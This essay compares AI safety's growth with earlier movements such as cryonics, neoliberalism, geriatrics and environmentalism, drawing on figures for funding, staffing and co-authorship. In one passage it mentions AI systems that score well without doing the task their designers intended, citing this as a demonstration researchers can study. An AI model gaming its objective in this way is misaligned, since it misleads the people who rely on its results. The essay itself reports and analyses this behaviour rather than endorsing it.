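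The choice of fields is a bigger problem. Snodin says that he and Kinniment probably knew of these two failures through effective altruist and futurist circles, where people may be especially likely to discuss ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. If so, they partly selected for fields that had met pushback. Atomically precise manufacturing is also the same field as Muehlhauser's molecular nanotechnology, so the two studies share one of their few failures and don't independently support each other.

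The comparison also doesn't show which came first. Scientists may have pushed back because there were no prototypes. Snodin also found that pushback tended to appear as other factors improved, perhaps because a more prominent field attracts more critics.

Fame does not seem necessary for a field to succeed, since most of the successful fields had not attracted wide public interest when they became self-sustaining. But publicity did help cultured meat, when a televised burger tasting in 2013 made the idea better known and less off-putting. Drexler and Ettinger had no such product to show and could publicise only their predictions.

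### Whether AI safety has made the same enemies

These cases are relevant to attempts to build a mass movement around AI safety. If public campaigning irritates AI researchers, the field could lose the people best able to do the technical work. Karnofsky worried about this in 2016.

But popular writing also seems to have helped recruit those people. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's essays and Harry Potter fan fiction shaped their decision to enter the field. This was the kind of popular outreach Muehlhauser warns about, because it came well before most of the technical work.

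The cryonics case is also a stronger warning to people who want to do AI safety research than to people who want to pass AI laws, though the two groups share a reputation. Cryonicists needed cryobiologists because hardly anyone else knew how to preserve frozen tissue. A campaign for better safety methods could not succeed with many AI researchers against it, but a campaign for AI laws could, because it needs voters and legislators.

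AI safety's clearest measured divide is with AI ethics, whose researchers study present harms such as biased decisions and a lack of accountability. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined people in the same category. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two communities. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within a category rose to 90.7 percent.

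Roytburg and Miller trace the divide to complaints on both sides. Ethics researchers object that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers find that calls for justice are hard to turn into engineering. Both complaints resemble the disparagement in Muehlhauser's second step, but the figures measure how far apart the two groups are in the co-authorship network, not how hostile they are. People in different specialities often don't write papers together, and the statistical tests compare this network with randomly shuffled versions of itself, not with other pairs of specialities. Many researchers also fall between the two groups, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had matched both the safety and the ethics keywords.

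Mainstream AI researchers have done nothing comparable to the cryobiologists' bylaw. Cryonicists couldn't get two abstracts about dogs published, whereas the same dataset contains 2,874 papers that matched only the safety keywords. Those papers come from a set of twelve conferences, nine of which cover machine learning or language processing in general.

Part of the reason is that AI safety researchers have something to test. People can show working AI systems failing, for instance when a system scores well without doing the task its designers intended. In Snodin's terms, these demonstrations are something like early prototypes. They give both sides an experiment to argue about, which cryonicists and cryobiologists mostly lacked. They do not show that AI will cause a catastrophe, and a sceptic can accept every one of them and still think that fear is far-fetched.

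Concern about AI safety also has support within AI research. Bengio is a leading AI researcher, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave. Drexler had no chemist of similar standing arguing his case, at least in Muehlhauser's account.

A field that its neighbours accept risks being influenced by them. Transformer reports that AI safety work has been moving out of universities and into AI companies and better-funded non-profits. A commenter on Snodin's report pointed out that a field could count as self-sustaining while depending on money from companies that want to influence its findings, perhaps to avoid regulation. Cryobiologists could not have influenced cryonics in this way, because they refused to have anything to do with it.

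## How patrons, interests and outside events made fields grow

Cryonics never had patrons rich enough to change its direction. Muehlhauser's other five cases had more money, either from a few foundations and companies or from many small donors. What its backers stood to gain and events outside its control both affected how each field grew.

| Case | Who paid | Who stood to gain | What helped from outside |
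|---|---|---|---|
| Neoliberalism | A few foundations, businesses and rich individuals | Big business and the wealthy | The economic crises of the 1970s |
| Conservative legal movement | Conservative foundations and companies | Business, in part | Law professors had made little use of economics |
| American geriatrics | Chiefly the Hartford Foundation | Older patients and those who treat them | An ageing population |
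| American environmentalism | Members and small donors | The public, thinly spread | A jump in public concern; favourable court rulings |
| Animal advocacy | Members and small donors, until recently | Animals | Rising wealth in the 19th century |

### Neoliberalism and its backers

In 1938, 26 intellectuals met to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. They wanted a "third way" between socialism and 19th-century laissez-faire, and one of them, Alexander Rüstow, named it neoliberalism. World War II interrupted their work, but the meeting inspired the economist Friedrich Hayek to found the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947. Hayek persuaded many supporters and donors to put aside short-term politics and spend decades winning over academics, journalists and think-tank staff.

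For most of the next 25 years, governments in the US and Britain followed rival ideas. In the 1970s, inflation and stagnation occurred together, the Bretton Woods monetary system collapsed, and many people blamed Keynesian economics. The neoliberals had an alternative ready, along with supporters in universities and government. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan had both won power by the end of 1980.

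Muehlhauser thinks this familiar story leaves out the most important factor, which is that neoliberal policies favoured big business and rich people, who could afford to promote them. He warns that Hayek's strategy might not work as well for ideas without such backers.

Business interests can't explain the timing, because companies would also have gained from deregulation in 1950. The crises probably mattered at least as much. The ideas may also have changed over time. According to Muehlhauser's summary, the historian Ben Jackson argues that many early neoliberals thought a free society needed substantial regulation and redistribution. Businesses had little reason to fund advocacy for either.

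### Conservative funders who changed course

The American conservative legal movement had some of the same intellectual roots, but at first its only successful part was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser follows, gives much of the credit to the organiser Henry Manne, who raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors and for similar training for judges. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended the training, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. The attendance figure doesn't show how many judges ruled differently afterwards.

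Much of Manne's money came from passive funders, but the John M. Olin Foundation, which learned about law and economics from him, became an active one. It paid for programmes at elite law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted them too. From 1985 to 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million. The money had a large effect partly because there was so much easy work to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for telling bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

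Conservative public-interest law firms, which took cases to advance a cause, did much worse. Each covered a region, which tied it to local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when government intervention favoured their own companies.

In 1980 Michael Horowitz described these failings in a report for the Scaife Foundation, which also reached many other conservative donors. He told them to organise by issue, depend less on business and compete with liberals in the universities. He also criticised spending on work that was easy to count but achieved little. Many foundations cut their support for the activities he criticised, and by the 1990s they had moved the money to newer groups. These included the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had founded, and law firms that brought important cases to the Supreme Court and won some. Business support, which had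 helped neoliberalism, was therefore partly a handicap for the conservative legal movement.

Teles warns against making "carbon copies" of these organisations, because they responded to particular weaknesses of American conservatism. He does draw some general lessons. The donors funded a range of projects and learned from the results, and they relied more on their own judgement of people than on numerical targets. Most of the change came from new organisations. But this is the history of a successful movement, so it can't show how often donors who trust their own judgement go wrong.

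### Geriatrics and the Hartford Foundation

In the early 1980s the John A. Hartford Foundation dropped its other areas to focus almost entirely on geriatrics. The specialty already had journals and textbooks, but it was small for a country with so many people approaching old age. Muehlhauser counts 560 grants by 2012, totalling $451 million, for training, research, new centres and courses. The foundation also worked with grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject even without a grant.

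Hartford spent about $15 million a year, compared with roughly $1 million a year for law and economics in the late 1980s. Training clinicians is expensive, and the size of a field's budget is weak evidence of how far the field will spread.

### Movements without rich patrons

The environmental movement grew very fast, even though its campaigns often cost large companies money and spread their benefits thinly across many people. Gallup asked Americans which national problems should get more government attention, and the share choosing air and water pollution rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985.

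Foundations gave seed money to nearly all the new environmental organisations, but they had little to do with most of the 12,000 or so local events on the first Earth Day in 1970. About half of 30 leading national groups started between 1967 and 1973, when public concern was already rising. This suggests that the concern helped create the groups, though they presumably added to it.

The environmental movement was also lucky. Senator Henry Jackson came up with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and Muehlhauser finds that the main environmental groups had almost no part in it. The bill nearly lost its vague wording about environmental impact statements. Campaigners later noticed that they could use this wording to sue federal agencies, and the courts interpreted it broadly. The groups still needed money and lawyers to take advantage of the opportunity.

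Animal advocates had no wealthy beneficiaries either. Many of them seem to have joined because of a book. When Bollard asked roughly 40 leaders of the movement what had drawn them to it, more than half named Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). Campaigners also learned to make opposing them expensive. In 2008 the Humane Society of the United States helped win a California ballot measure against small crates for pigs and calves. When it announced a similar measure in Michigan, farmers there lobbied for a ban with a slower timetable to avoid a costly campaign.

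Muehlhauser's description of the funding is now out of date, at least for farm animal welfare. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* lists it among the areas where Coefficient Giving is the main or only funder.

### AI safety's growth since 2017

80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that itself does field-building, says a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did in 2025. According to a detailed tally from September 2025, about 600 people did technical work and 500 worked in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

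The tally comes from searching for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then estimating their staff from their websites. It misses people who do relevant research at universities or companies without calling it AI safety. It also includes some people who mostly work on other things, and lists one organisation, Apart Research, twice with different staff numbers. The AI companies seem to have few safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

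These totals are probably already too low. Kairos, which supports university groups, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving and doubled in size within six months. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grantmaking website Manifund.

Funding has grown even faster. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, though $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI. It reached $81.7 million in 2021. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and gives a forecast of more than $1 billion for 2026. These later figures also include security and field-building, so they aren't directly comparable with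 the earlier ones.

Governments became large funders around 2023, when Britain set up its AI Safety Institute. A hand-collected dataset of 323 events, running to mid-2026, includes $764 million in itemised grants, of which about $339 million is from government programmes. Its compiler concludes that government money has overtaken philanthropy. But the dataset includes only what one person found, and some government entries are planned budgets. It also lacks a total for Coefficient Giving in 2025, when that funder committed more than all the dataset's government programmes combined. The government share has clearly grown since 2023, but philanthropists probably still give more.

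There is less evidence on what the training achieves. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with the tally of 1,100 people in the whole field, so either the tally misses a lot of people or BlueDot defines an AI safety job more broadly. 80,000 Hours suggests that if the courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people about 10 percent more likely to enter the field, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10 percent is illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

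### How much of the growth came from ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public interest in AI surged. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to this interest, but thinks the field would have grown much less without field-building. It cites a Coefficient Giving survey in which about 60 percent of respondents named a field-building project, such as a student group, among the main influences on their careers. But the survey covered people who had already joined the field or seemed likely to, and some of those who credited a project might have joined without it.

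Growth before ChatGPT provides a rough baseline. A curve fitted to data from 2022 predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, and the later tally found 620. By those numbers, the earlier trend would account for somewhat more than half of the increase since 2022. But the two counts may not cover the same kinds of organisation, and earlier advances in AI may have contributed to the trend. Non-technical staff grew about fivefold over the same period. The largest employer on the non-technical list is the European AI Office, a public body rather than a philanthropic project, with an estimated 50 people.

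Research output suggests that ChatGPT and later models played a larger role. A keyword search found 427 preprints on AI safety in 2022 and 3,813 in 2025, a ninefold rise. The number of staff at safety organisations less than tripled, so many of the extra papers probably came from researchers elsewhere who now had capable models to study. Some authors may only have adopted the vocabulary of AI safety.

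ChatGPT was only partly an outside event. Safety researchers had helped develop the method OpenAI used to train it on human ratings, and Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some critics think the field has done harm by speeding up AI progress. If they are right, the field grew partly in response to a problem it had made worse.

Neoliberalism is probably the closest parallel to this mixture of causes. Years of preparation had produced people and organisations, and then an event gave governments and other researchers a reason to want them. The available figures are too rough to show how much the preparation and the event each contributed.

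### Which patrons AI safety has

In its early years, AI safety looked most like geriatrics, with one foundation paying for much of the obvious work. Its funding is still concentrated. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026, based on the sum of the estimates in Manifund's table. Some of those estimates are guesses, and the table counts some money twice.

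Moskovitz's influence also extends beyond Coefficient. He is providing $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which previously relied on Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. However, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the organization directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes.

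Relying on a few donors is risky. The FTX Future Fund gave $18.7 million to named AI safety projects in 2022, then shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Even a reliable donor can be wrong about what to fund, and Coefficient Giving has said that other funders could correct its blind spots.

AI companies have reasons to support some AI safety work. Training on human ratings made chatbots more useful as well as easier to control, and is now standard in building commercial models. Research like this has natural backers, as neoliberalism did. Manifund expects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

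Other proposals would cost the companies money. California's SB 1047 would have required safety tests and a way to shut models down, and made developers liable for some harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the state passed a milder law focused on transparency the next year. Environmentalism is a better model for measures like SB 1047, because they need enough public support to overcome opposition from industry. Small donors also matter more for such measures, because US law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures from funding political campaigns and tightly limits their support for lobbying.

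Horowitz's complaint about businessmen suggests that safety groups should worry about funders who agree with them only while it is profitable. Some funders have taken precautions. By default, Coefficient Giving donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants can't affect its own wealth. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

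### The case for more field-building and the complaints about it

The main argument for field-building is that someone who helps ten people into useful jobs may achieve more than they would by doing one such job themselves. 80,000 Hours adds that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field, and that safety organisations struggle to fill senior posts. Coefficient Giving argues for spending soon, because organisations need time to hire and expand before more money arrives.

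Coefficient has also become a more active funder. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes how it closed an open call for proposals so that staff could work on strategy and look for people to start projects. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation. It approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. The conservative donors Teles describes worked in a similar way, placing a lot of trust in people they knew. But a typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, which makes an outside review like Horowitz's more valuable.

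A common criticism is that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. In the EA Forum post *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, guneyulasturker (2025) says the talent pipeline has become "over-optimized for researchers". 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds. The research fellows would outnumber the technical staff in the 2025 tally by more than three to one, so unless organisations grow very quickly, many of them won't find jobs in the field. One policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it.

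Drexler, whose own field stalled, replied to guneyulasturker with a different complaint. He thinks AI safety researchers assume that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, with a single viewpoint and its own goals, and have neglected safer ways to organise intelligence. If he is right, recruiting more people won't help much while the courses they take teach the same assumption.
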